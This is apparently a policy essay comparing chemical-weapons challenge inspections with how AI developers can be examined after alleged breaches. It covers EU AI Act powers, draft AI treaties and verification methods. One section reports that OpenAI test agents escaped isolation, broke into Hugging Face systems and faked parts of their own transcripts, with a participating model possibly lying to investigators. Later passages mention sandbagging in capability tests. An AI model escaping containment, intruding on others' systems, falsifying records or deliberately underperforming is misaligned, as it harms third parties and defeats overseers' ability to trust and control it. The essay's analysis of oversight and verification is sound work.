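The Director-General's account of the ad hoc missions is in effect a calmer reply to these warnings, which are also hard to test. The "near future" of 2002 passed long ago, but nobody had said how many years of disuse would destroy the deterrent or how anyone could tell that it was gone.

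The absence of requests can't settle the matter, because both readings predict it. Suppose someone starts out thinking the two equally likely. If the power deters violations, there would be little to inspect, and the chance of 28 years without a request might be 90%. If disuse has emptied the power, governments have given up on it, and the chance might be 95%. These figures are invented, but they show how little the silence tells anyone. The probability of the disuse reading rises from 50% to only:

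0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

What governments did during those years is more informative. If the power were working well, it would be surprising for a government to accuse another of hiding thousands of tonnes of chemical agent and still not request an inspection. Say that, given the silence, the chance of such an episode is 20% on the deterrence reading and 60% on the disuse reading. The probability of disuse then becomes:

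(0.95 × 0.60) / (0.95 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 76%

The second step holds only if the accusation is sincere and reasonably well founded. A government that exaggerates for political effect has good reason not to request an inspection, however well the power to request one deters violations.

Syria provides firmer evidence, because the new authorities have confirmed that the Assad government's declaration was false. On 15 June 2026 they added facilities, materials, munitions and storage sites that it had left out, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR 2026). AP reported that in July the Council approved plans to destroy part of the newly declared stockpile at Al Qutayfah, north of Damascus. It included materials for making a nerve agent.

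Assad's government kept parts of its chemical weapons programme hidden for 11 years, although any member of the convention could have requested a challenge inspection. That possibility did not deter concealment in Syria, but it may still deter other governments, since few are as desperate as one fighting a civil war or have an ally like Russia to shield them at the Security Council. The Syrian case also does not show that the disuse of challenge inspections was to blame, because Assad might have hidden the same items even if members had regularly requested inspections.

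Better evidence would have to come from inside governments. Former members of Syria's programme are now talking to the OPCW, and investigators could ask them whether they ever moved or split up stocks for fear of a challenge inspection. If they never considered the possibility, that would support the disuse reading. American files on Iran could show whether officials considered a request and, if so, why they dropped it. A first request would also be informative, especially if other states began correcting their declarations soon afterwards.

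### Proposals to end the disuse

The most direct proposal is to make challenge inspections ordinary. The workshop participants thought one or two a year would be healthy. Some wanted governments to accept a lower threshold of evidence and political concern for requesting one, though participants expected many member states to oppose this. Britain also told the OPCW that inspections deter best if they happen reasonably often. India answered that entering another's house should not be "a casual, routine, repetitive activity" and warned that routine use without safeguards would invite abuse.

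Asada suggests that a state direct the first request at a friendly state. The Convention allows an inspection to clarify "any questions" about possible non-compliance, which he reads as including technical ones. If Canada had a minor question about a Dutch chemical plant, for example, the two governments could go through the whole procedure with little risk of a quarrel, and other states might follow.

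Asada admits that such a request could look irregular. The workshop's experts were more critical of this kind of idea. They thought that using a challenge inspection for a trivial violation would be counterproductive, and that a request without a real foundation could do as much harm as no requests at all. A friendly inspection would also leave out the hardest part, which is getting an unwilling government to cooperate.

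European governments made a similar procedure routine. Under a 1986 agreement on military transparency, a state could request an inspection only if it doubted another state's compliance and gave its reasons. States requested inspections so regularly that the 1994 version dropped both conditions. Asada doubts that the OPCW can copy this. The European agreements were political documents that governments could revise easily, whereas changing the Convention would require a formal amendment. European states were also already requesting inspections before the conditions were dropped, but no OPCW member has ever requested a challenge inspection.

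Greengarden proposes joint requests as a way to reduce the risk of retaliation. If several states make the accusation together, no single state stands out as a target. Forty-five states put joint questions to Russia in 2021, so such coalitions are possible. But the accused state could still retaliate by requesting an inspection of one member. A larger group also has more people who might leak the location, and the accused government could more easily present the request as the work of a hostile bloc.

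In 2000, South Africa proposed a type of inspection between routine and challenge inspections that would settle technical questions without an accusation. The International Atomic Energy Agency had set a precedent after Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme came to light in 1991. It drew up a protocol that lets its inspectors visit places in the states that accept it to resolve inconsistencies in those states' reports, even when they do not suspect a violation.

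Such visits would be much less politically charged, but member states would first have to agree to them. Asada thinks they will not accept another burden on their chemical industries without getting something in return. Developing countries had rejected a similar British idea during the negotiations. And if the visits did work, governments might have even less reason to request a challenge inspection.

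Regular exercises are the easiest step, and the OPCW already encourages states to host them. They keep inspectors in practice and teach hosts how to protect secrets. But because everyone involved has agreed to take part, an exercise can show a violator only that the OPCW is able to inspect, not that any government would be willing to request a real inspection.

After years without a challenge inspection, many assumed that the first would have to expose a clear violation. In their last suggestion, the workshop's experts advised the requesting state to say from the start that it wanted to clarify a concern, not catch a violator in the act. It should add that a failure to find proof would not necessarily mean that the accused state was complying.

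This would make a clean result less embarrassing for the accuser, but it would be unfair to an innocent state. A government that opens its buildings, hands over its records and still gets no credit has less reason to cooperate fully next time. The accuser would do better to say in advance which findings would reduce its suspicion, and then acknowledge them publicly if the inspectors report them. A joint request on those terms, about a genuine concern at one named site, seems the most promising way to start. It would require no change to the Convention, but a few governments would have to risk being publicly wrong.

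## How accusations open AI developers to outside examination today

No treaty in force lets a government demand a challenge inspection of an AI developer over its models, although researchers have proposed treaties that would. Outside access prompted by an alleged breach, rather than by a routine schedule, therefore depends on domestic law or the developer's consent. By late 2026 the European Commission had the clearest legal power to obtain such access.

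### Who can set the European powers in motion

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which underlie chatbots and AI agents. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. Providers' duties under the Act began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

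People who suspect a breach can use a complaint tool or a whistleblower tool, both confidential, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Downstream providers, the companies that build products on someone else's model, have their own channel. None of these lets the accuser examine anything. Downstream providers have slightly more standing than other accusers, because if their complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear their views before closing them.

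A panel of 60 independent scientists can make a more formal accusation. Under Article 90 of the Act, it may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must give reasons and describe the facts, but it does not have to allege a breach, since a company could follow every rule and still produce a dangerous model.

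An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. With 60 members, that is 31 votes. An alert puts the matter before the Commission but does not oblige it to use its powers, and the Commission can also act without one.

### From written questions to the model itself

The Commission can start by using Article 91 to request the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The scientific panel can also prompt such a request if it substantiates its reasons, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*.

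If a provider's answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It may also evaluate one of the most advanced models to investigate a systemic risk, without first finding those answers insufficient. *Article 92* requires each request for access to state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline. The Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

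Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, examiners may access the source code, the hosting infrastructure and the model's weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which largely determine its behaviour. Examiners may also inspect and change the system's state while they use it, and they may receive every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can make the provider switch off logging that would record what the examiners do.

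Managed access lets an inspected state restrict what inspectors see, but an AI provider may not impose constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". The examiners' duty of confidentiality is the main protection for the provider's secrets, though the access must still suit the purpose of the evaluation. The provider can object to an expert who lacks independence, and the Commission must consider any contracts the expert had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

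The European power is weaker in other ways. Article 92 provides for access to a model but does not mention searching offices or interviewing staff. It also has no equivalent of the Convention's 108-hour limit. The Commission sets a deadline in each case, so an examination could begin quickly or after months of correspondence.

A provider that refuses access breaks the law and risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. A company might still prefer the fine if access would reveal something more damaging. The Commission has a stronger threat in urgent cases, because it can keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding of a breach, before it opens formal proceedings.

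The provider carries much of the burden of production, since it must supply the documents and access, but the burden of persuasion seems to stay with the Commission. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The implementing regulation also refers to information "necessary to prove an infringement", which suggests that providers do not have to prove their innocence.

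### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, so he probably saw the requests himself. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests from the European Commission. In one, the Commission asked unnamed recipients, reportedly including developers of some of the most advanced models, about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. These requests look more like a check on a whole industry than a response to accusations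 against particular companies.

Mondaq explains that replying to a "simple request for information" about certain AI *systems* is voluntary, although a misleading reply can lead to a fine. For general-purpose *models*, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says that a provider also faces a fine for failing to respond. The requests of August 2026 concerned models, so ignoring them would have been risky.

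By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the written replies but had not yet examined a model. Arab48's *The European AI Act Enters Its Practical Enforcement Test* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, had replied, and that the requests did not in themselves establish a breach. It says the replies concerned safety and security, whereas Mondaq links the figure of 30 to copyright and training data.

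### What OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its findings. It also invited METR, which tests advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour.

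The arrangement resembled an OPCW technical assistance visit, except that the host, OpenAI, was also the party whose conduct was in question. OpenAI could have declined to invite anyone, and Hugging Face, the victim, had no right to send its own examiner.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation. Two METR employees and one from Redwood agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI also chose the period, from 26 June to 13 July. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

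The visit was supposed to last two days, but the examiners spent six days on site. During their first two stays, they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that this selection was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search. In total, they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they spoke with nine researchers in some depth.

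They also tested whether the records were complete by drawing 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is better evidence than an assurance from OpenAI, although the messages also came from OpenAI.

Other limits were harder to overcome:

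- The examiners could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either.
- They could request data from OpenAI's infrastructure but could not search it themselves.
- They could not rule out that agents had altered some of the records, because some had learned to fake parts of their own transcripts.
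- They had too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the attack. They could not exclude the possibility that it had lied to them.

The agreement excluded several important subjects. The examiners did not assess whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned remedies, the claims in its report, and a compromise of its infrastructure that continued after 13 July.

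OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 and cut some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also admits that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future influenced its judgment in drafting and editing, though it stands by its findings.

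Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong criticised these terms. One argued that the report was not independent in any sense, because OpenAI could edit it and the examiners needed the company's goodwill for future access. The same reader said the law should compel companies to accept investigations after serious incidents. Another replied that OpenAI had twice let the examiners return for more data.

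The criticism of the terms is fair, but "in any sense" goes too far. METR disclosed the restrictions and published findings embarrassing to OpenAI, including that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The report is good evidence of what the agents did in one week, but it can't show whether OpenAI had run its tests responsibly, because nobody was allowed to examine that.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has said that for a more thorough investigation, investigators would need to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, the investigators interviewed staff and had most of the transcripts, but could not run the main model or search its training data.

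The EU's powers under the AI Act might not have filled that gap. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and OpenAI says that the main model was an internal prototype it never intended to release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. That may include the early stages of a model that a company later sells, but the argument is weaker for a prototype that is only ever used inside the company.

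### Inquiries in Australia and the United States

In Australia's parliamentary inquiry into OpenAI's access to a government portal, a foreign state is seeking answers from a developer. Parliamentary committees there can summon witnesses and demand documents, but they have little practical means of enforcing a summons abroad. Officials can examine the portal's logs in Australia, much as Ukraine could hand over soil from its own trenches. The inquiry would largely depend on OpenAI's cooperation to obtain the company's internal records in the United States.

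The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is better placed to get such records. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

Under US law, the FTC can demand documents, written answers and testimony. A company can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow a demand, but if the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The company must produce the evidence, but the FTC must prove any violation it alleges. These powers are better suited to questions such as whether a company misled customers about safety than to finding out what a model can do, which may require specialists to run it.

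### Voluntary commitments and the US-China channel

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the developer. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators could look into an accusation faster than a team that first has to negotiate entry. But the commitment does not let an accuser send them to examine a particular model, and a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can usually also restrict them.

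Later that month President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, external auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, according to NDTV Profit. An auditor might find a breach, but a rival company, a foreign government or a victim cannot use the accord to demand an audit.

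The United States also announced a channel with China for AI incidents, Axios reported. Either government could use it to send the other an accusation within hours. As announced, the channel does not entitle either government to examine a developer in the other's country, so it is closer to a clarification request under the convention than to an inspection, but it lacks the convention's 10-day deadline for an answer.

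| Route | What starts it | Who examines, and what | Can the developer refuse? | Who must show what |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU information request | The Commission's decision, sometimes prompted by the scientific panel | AI Office: documents and answers | Not without risking a fine | The provider supplies information on its compliance |
| EU evaluation | Insufficient answers or a suspected systemic risk | AI Office or its experts: the model, possibly with code and weights | Not without risking a fine | The provider gives access; the Commission must establish a breach |
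| METR and Redwood examination | OpenAI's invitation after an incident | Three researchers: transcripts, messages and interviews | Yes | OpenAI supplied what it had agreed to share |
| Australian inquiry | Parliament's decision | Parliamentarians: testimony and documents | In practice, for records held abroad | The company answers questions |
| FTC inquiry | The FTC's decision | FTC staff: documents, answers and testimony | Only if a court agrees | The company produces evidence; the FTC must prove a violation |
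| Embedded evaluators | The developer's commitment | Outside specialists: whatever the developer agrees to | Yes | Whatever the two sides agree |
| White House accord | The company's signature | External auditors: internal controls | Yes | No enforceable duty |
| US-China channel | A message from either government | Nobody | Not applicable | No announced duty |

None of these routes gives the accuser a right of access like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government with a well-founded suspicion about an American AI developer would have to persuade the European Commission or the FTC to investigate, or hope that the company invited outside examiners.

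## What a challenge inspection of an AI developer would need

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would create challenge inspections of AI sites, modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The inspected state would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. But an inspection would first need the consent of a council that starts with two members, the United States and China. As written, either country could block an inspection of itself.

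### What the proposals say about inspection on suspicion

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out a draft agreement intended to halt progress towards AI that far surpasses humans. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly fewer than were used to train some of the best models of August 2025. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000, would have to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Challenge inspections would cover suspected sites.

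| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft AI agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to answer a question about compliance | 10 days | 36 hours to acknowledge it, 5 days to clarify |
| Council's role | Can stop an inspection with 31 of 41 votes | Must approve each inspection by consensus |
| Latest access to an undeclared site | 108 hours after the inspectors arrive | 24 hours after the council calls for the inspection |
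| Limit on inspections | None | 20 a year in each member's territory |

Another version of the text, *Article X* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires a majority of the council instead of consensus. This makes no difference while the council has only two members, because a majority then requires both.

The draft makes an inspection harder to authorise than an attack. A single member may sabotage or destroy AI hardware on "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement, and the council reviews the action afterwards. The draft calls this a last resort and says that, outside emergencies, a state should first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council, but its examples do not include an inspection. A member could therefore attack without first requesting an inspection, as three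 governments did in Syria in 2018.

Other researchers give inspections a smaller role. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification: security features inside chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to chips, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. It treats inspections for hidden clusters as a supplement, because a company could conceal a data centre or spread its training over many small ones.

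Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes needs special verification hardware in data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides have checked and that can run tests without exposing secrets.

Two proposals from 2026 draw directly on the chemical precedent. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to verify a ban on certain AI research. One is an international search warrant, which might need approval from a judge appointed with the host country's consent. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) proposes that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an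 accusation.

None of these works follows a single accusation from the request to the judgment. Doing so shows which chemical rules would still work.

### A prohibited run at a named data centre

Suppose states A and B have joined an agreement that bans training runs above 10^24 operations. State A alleges that a company in state B is carrying one out at a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 such chips would take about two years to reach the limit, on realistic but optimistic assumptions. At the same efficiency, 10,000 chips would need:

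(16 × 730 days) / 10,000 ≈ 1.2 days, or about 28 hours

The company could complete the prohibited run four times in the 120 hours that an inspected state may take to open an undeclared chemical site. It could complete most of one run even in the draft's 24 hours. Unless inspectors were already in the building, they would probably arrive after the run had ended and have to reconstruct it from records.

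A higher limit would make the inspectors' work easier. If the agreement banned only runs above 10^26 operations, the same data centre would need almost four months to reach that limit, so inspectors could catch the run in progress.

### What state A would have to show

The draft agreement calls for "credible information about dangerous AI activities" but does not define it. Electricity use alone should not be enough. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, and an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw that much power around the clock.

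A witness would be more useful. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, so a large training run involves many people who might talk. That number may shrink as AI takes over more of the work. Scher points to the American financial regulator's whistleblower programme as a model for encouraging witnesses. It pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

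As in a chemical request, state A should not have to reveal its source. But it should name the company, the data centre, the suspected dates and the approximate size of the run. Without these details, an honest company could not know which records to produce to answer the accusation, and inspectors would have a pretext for a general search.

Accusations of banned research would be much harder to make specific. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100s. A challenge inspection could do little about a project that small unless an insider revealed its location.

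### Who could stop the request

Letting the council block an inspection by vote works for chemical weapons partly because nearly every member has chemical plants that another member could ask to inspect, so the governments judging a request know they could face one themselves. But a few states host most of the leading AI developers, so most council members would have little fear of being inspected and little reason to block an inspection.

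The council's size also affects whether it could stop an inspection. If it had only two members and copied the chemical rule that excludes both parties to the dispute, nobody could vote, and every request between them would go ahead. In a council of 11, a three-quarters majority of all members would take nine votes, so all nine members outside the dispute would have to vote against the inspection to stop it.

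Host states would probably reject such odds. The approval rule in the MIRI draft has the opposite fault, because the accused state can refuse consent. But there is a serious argument for the rule. No agreement on advanced AI can work without the United States and China, and neither is likely to join if others can send inspectors into its best laboratories against its will.

In a larger council, letting an inspection proceed unless members vote to block it still seems better than requiring their approval, provided the accused cannot vote, because the accused's allies could withhold approval. Host states would then have to rely on managed access to protect their secrets, so they would need convincing proof in advance that it works.

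### Where the site begins and ends

A chemical inspection request specifies a perimeter around buildings, but a training run may have no such boundary. If the company rented half its chips from a cloud provider in state C and kept its backups in state D, inspectors at the named data centre would see only part of the run, and state B could not give them access to the rest.

An agreement could define the inspected site by the computing work done there instead of by its location. The perimeter would cover every machine that did work for a named company between two dates, along with its storage and backups. Each host state would have to admit inspectors to the machines on its territory under the same request. Billing records and network logs would help inspectors find the machines, though a company that rented chips through front companies could keep some from being found.

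Renting also makes it harder to assign blame. Baker and colleagues suggest that cloud providers and host governments should have to report violations, and that failure to report could indicate complicity. This seems fair for a provider that ignored an obvious alarm, but it is much less fair for one that protects its customers' privacy by not looking at what they compute. The agreement would first have to specify which signs a provider must watch for.

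### Freezing the evidence

During the 24 hours before access, the MIRI draft lets officials watch the site and inspect the people and vehicles leaving it. But the most important evidence would leave over the network. At 10 gigabits per second, the company could copy a one-terabyte model (a trillion parameters at one byte each) abroad in about 13 minutes and then delete the original.

A violator who moves drums of banned chemicals has to store them somewhere and may leave residues behind. Deleted files can also leave traces in backups, invoices and other companies' systems. But a copy of a model works as well as the original, so a developer could delete the model from the inspected site and keep using a copy elsewhere.

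The evidence therefore has to be preserved before inspectors get access to it. Within an hour of the notice, state B could order the company and its cloud provider to keep their training code, job logs, access records and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The company would also compute a hash of each file and send it to the inspectors. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so the company could later prove, without handing over the contents, that it had kept the original.

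A company could still delete many records in an hour. It would be better for companies to deposit hashes of their records routinely, before anyone accuses them. Inspectors could then detect missing or altered files. However, they could not use the hashes to tell whether a record was true when it was created, or to learn about a run that the company never recorded.

Privacy is a reason to delete records sooner. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive data for a short time, perhaps days, if routine checks find no discrepancy. That could suit continuous monitoring, but an accusation may come months after a run, when the data would be gone. Cost is a minor obstacle to longer storage, since they estimate that storing usage data adds about 0.01 percent or less to the cost of processing it. A reasonable compromise would be to keep logs and hashes for years and delete personal data early.

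### A state's duty and a company's evidence

Under the chemical model, state B would have the duty to demonstrate compliance, but the company has the logs and the model and employs the staff who understand them. If B merely asked for the records and the company refused, B could claim to have made every reasonable effort.

To close this gap, the agreement would have to require each member to pass laws, before any accusation, that give officials the power to freeze files, enter data centres and punish refusals. State B would then breach its duty if it failed to use those powers. A company that defied a lawful order would face penalties at home, and B would still have to look for evidence elsewhere, such as at the cloud provider.

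Sometimes the company will want to cooperate but the state will not. If B's army uses the same data centre, officials might close it to inspectors and leave an innocent developer under suspicion. The Convention gives only the state the right to demonstrate compliance. An AI agreement could also let the company submit records directly to inspectors, once officials have removed military secrets. Governments would dislike this, because a company could then contradict them in front of foreign inspectors.

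Baker and colleagues mention two ways to treat a refusal to cooperate. States could presume that it indicates a violation, or they could define it as a violation in its own right. The second is safer because a company may refuse out of fear that a competitor will steal its methods. If the refusal is itself a breach, states can punish it without claiming to know what the company ran on its chips.

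### Managed access to chips, records and models

The OPCW's inspectors bring an instrument that can identify a listed nerve agent in a sample, but no comparable instrument can show what an idle chip computed last month. Inspectors of an AI developer would have to combine several methods, each of which gives part of the answer.

Inspectors could start with the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as deployable now, although it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors could count the chips, compare serial numbers with purchase records and look at the cabling. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables would be evidence against the accusation. But inspectors see only what is there on the day, and technicians can replace cables before or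 after the visit.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often substitute for technical checks that do not exist yet. This is true for finding chips, but less so for establishing what they were used for, because a person standing beside a server learns very little about what it has run.

Power records can help inspectors check past activity, because they show when the chips were busy and may distinguish training from ordinary use. In 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours, and the prohibited run would take about 280,000 of them, or 4 percent. Even if the company accounted for all its other work, a 5 percent error in the estimates from the meters could hide the run. An error of that size could not hide a run a hundred times larger, which would occupy the whole data centre for months.

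Inspectors could also check the training records by repeating part of the training. The company would provide two successive checkpoints, along with the data and code it used to get from the first to the second. The inspectors would rerun that segment and see whether they reached the same result. Small differences can occur even when the records are accurate, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order, so the two sides would have to agree on a tolerance beforehand.

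Sampling keeps the inspectors' work manageable. Suppose a company divides its records into 1,000 segments and has falsified 20. If inspectors repeat 50 segments chosen at random, they have about a 65 percent chance of including a false one. With 150, the chance rises to 96 percent. These odds apply only to declared work. A secret run would have no segments to sample, so inspectors would still need to account for all the chips.

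The least intrusive way to inspect the model itself is to test it on the developer's premises and release only the result. Baker and colleagues describe a system in which the company loads its model onto computers that both sides have inspected and that can output only a few bits, such as "pass" or "fail". The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted a related technology with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues warn that existing versions are probably vulnerable to hacking. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful that new tools could make rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms.

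A pass-or-fail test has the same weakness as the blinding software on the OPCW's instruments, since inspectors cannot investigate an odd result they never see. They would also have to make sure the company had loaded the right model. Matching the model's hash to the hash of a checkpoint from the disputed run would help, if the company had deposited the checkpoint's hash earlier.

Interviews would fill some of the gaps. Scher cites the OPCW's interviews as a precedent, but inspectors in a challenge inspection have to negotiate for interviews, so an AI agreement should guarantee a minimum number. To conceal an undeclared run, the engineers who worked on it would all have to tell the same false story, which is harder to prepare in a day than wiping a disk.

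### Two claims that need different proof

The company can support a claim that a run of a given size did not happen at a data centre during a given period by accounting for every chip there on those dates. With a complete inventory and accurate meters, inspectors might become quite confident that the claim is true. They would learn nothing about chips elsewhere, and the company could have moved the run to another site, so they would have to limit their report's conclusions to that data centre.

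The claim that a model cannot do something has no such limits. One successful test proves that a model has an ability, but any number of failed tests may mean only that the testers didn't prompt it in the right way. Scher and colleagues note that a new prompting method could make an old model perform much better. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, among the open-ended challenges of testing.

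Even a simple test leaves doubt about what a model can do. If a model fails a dangerous task 100 times out of 100, its true success rate could still be about 3 percent, because a model with that rate would fail all 100 attempts in about one test out of 20. A user who can try thousands of times would then succeed often. This calculation also assumes the testers gave the model the best possible instructions.

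A state can therefore reasonably be required to show that the company ran an agreed set of tests, with agreed tools and effort, on the right model, but it should never have to prove that the model lacks an ability. This fits the duty to make "every reasonable effort", which is a duty of conduct. Capability tests can also help detect undeclared training, and one of Scher's 28 mechanisms is to test models for unexplained gains in capability that may have come from it.

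### The report and the judgment

The inspectors could report facts without a verdict, as chemical weapons inspectors do. They might write that they found all 10,000 chips, that the company accounted for 93 percent of the chip-hours, that officials closed one hall, and that no deposited file was missing. The 7 percent unaccounted for would be enough for the alleged run, but it could also be due to maintenance, failed jobs or bad bookkeeping.

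The agreement would need to specify in advance how large a gap matters. OPCW inspectors start from declarations and lists of chemicals. AI inspectors would have no comparable baseline unless companies had already declared their chips and normal workloads, and without one, nobody could tell in a first inspection whether a 7 percent gap was unusual.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so AI inspectors have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. This overstates the contrast, because chemical inspectors also have to ask what a tank of chlorine is for. A ban on training runs above a fixed size would be simpler to apply than the Convention's test of intended use. The difficulty of judging capabilities arises when an agreement bans dangerous abilities instead of quantities of computing.

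The council's judgment would have more serious consequences than that of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Executive Council in The Hague. Under the MIRI draft, a finding of violation can lead to sanctions, the loss of chips or a recommendation to use force. If the council had only two members, a finding would require the accused either to vote against itself or to lose its vote, which would leave the accuser as the only judge. A panel of technical experts from other states could at least publish its own assessment of the facts before the council acted.

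### Five lessons from the chemical record, and their limits

**Clarification needs a deadline and someone to judge the answer.** The exchanges about Navalny settled nothing because nobody was responsible for judging the replies. An AI agreement could list the records that an answer must contain and let technical staff report within days whether they had received them. But questions also warn a violator, and the draft allows five days for clarification, the same 120 hours in which the company could have trained its model and wiped the disks. The order to preserve evidence should therefore go out before the questions, and an urgent inspection should not have to wait for the answers.

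**A secretariat should be able to start a request.** The OPCW's staff cannot, but the MIRI draft lets its council propose an inspection based on staff analysis. Andersson Sundén and colleagues go further by proposing automatic triggers, because they believe that accusers stay silent when a violator has a powerful patron. The chemical record can't confirm that explanation, since by the official count no state has faced a challenge inspection. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?*, a study of 99 verification mechanisms, finds that challenge inspections cluster in multilateral institutions.

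False alarms could overwhelm such a system. If automatic monitoring covered 1,000 data centres and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them each month, it would produce 120 false alarms a year. A country that hosted half the data centres would receive about 60, three times the draft's annual limit. A company could also learn what level of activity sets off the alarm and stay just below it. An alarm should first lead to questions and a closer look at the records, and a person should then decide whether to request an inspection.

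**Inspectors and hosts should practise regularly, using exercises with planted violations.** The published lessons of the chemical exercises left out how often inspectors missed a planted violation, and AI exercises should measure this. Organisers could hide a training run of known size among a data centre's ordinary work and count how many teams detect it. Host states would also learn whether managed access protects their secrets.

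Violators would learn from practice too, and its results would soon be out of date. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the cycle of AI progress at 6 to 24 months. They also estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading developers earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate might train people and then lose them to the companies they inspect. Short secondments from universities and national institutes could ease the shortage of inspectors, but they would not resolve the conflict of interest when an inspector hopes for a job at the company.

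**An accuser that abuses the inspection process should pay a penalty.** The Convention sets no amount, but an AI agreement could. If chips rent for $2 an hour each, shutting down 10,000 of them for an 84-hour inspection would cost about $1.7 million. The accuser could deposit part of that sum and lose it if the council found that the accuser had knowingly made a false statement.

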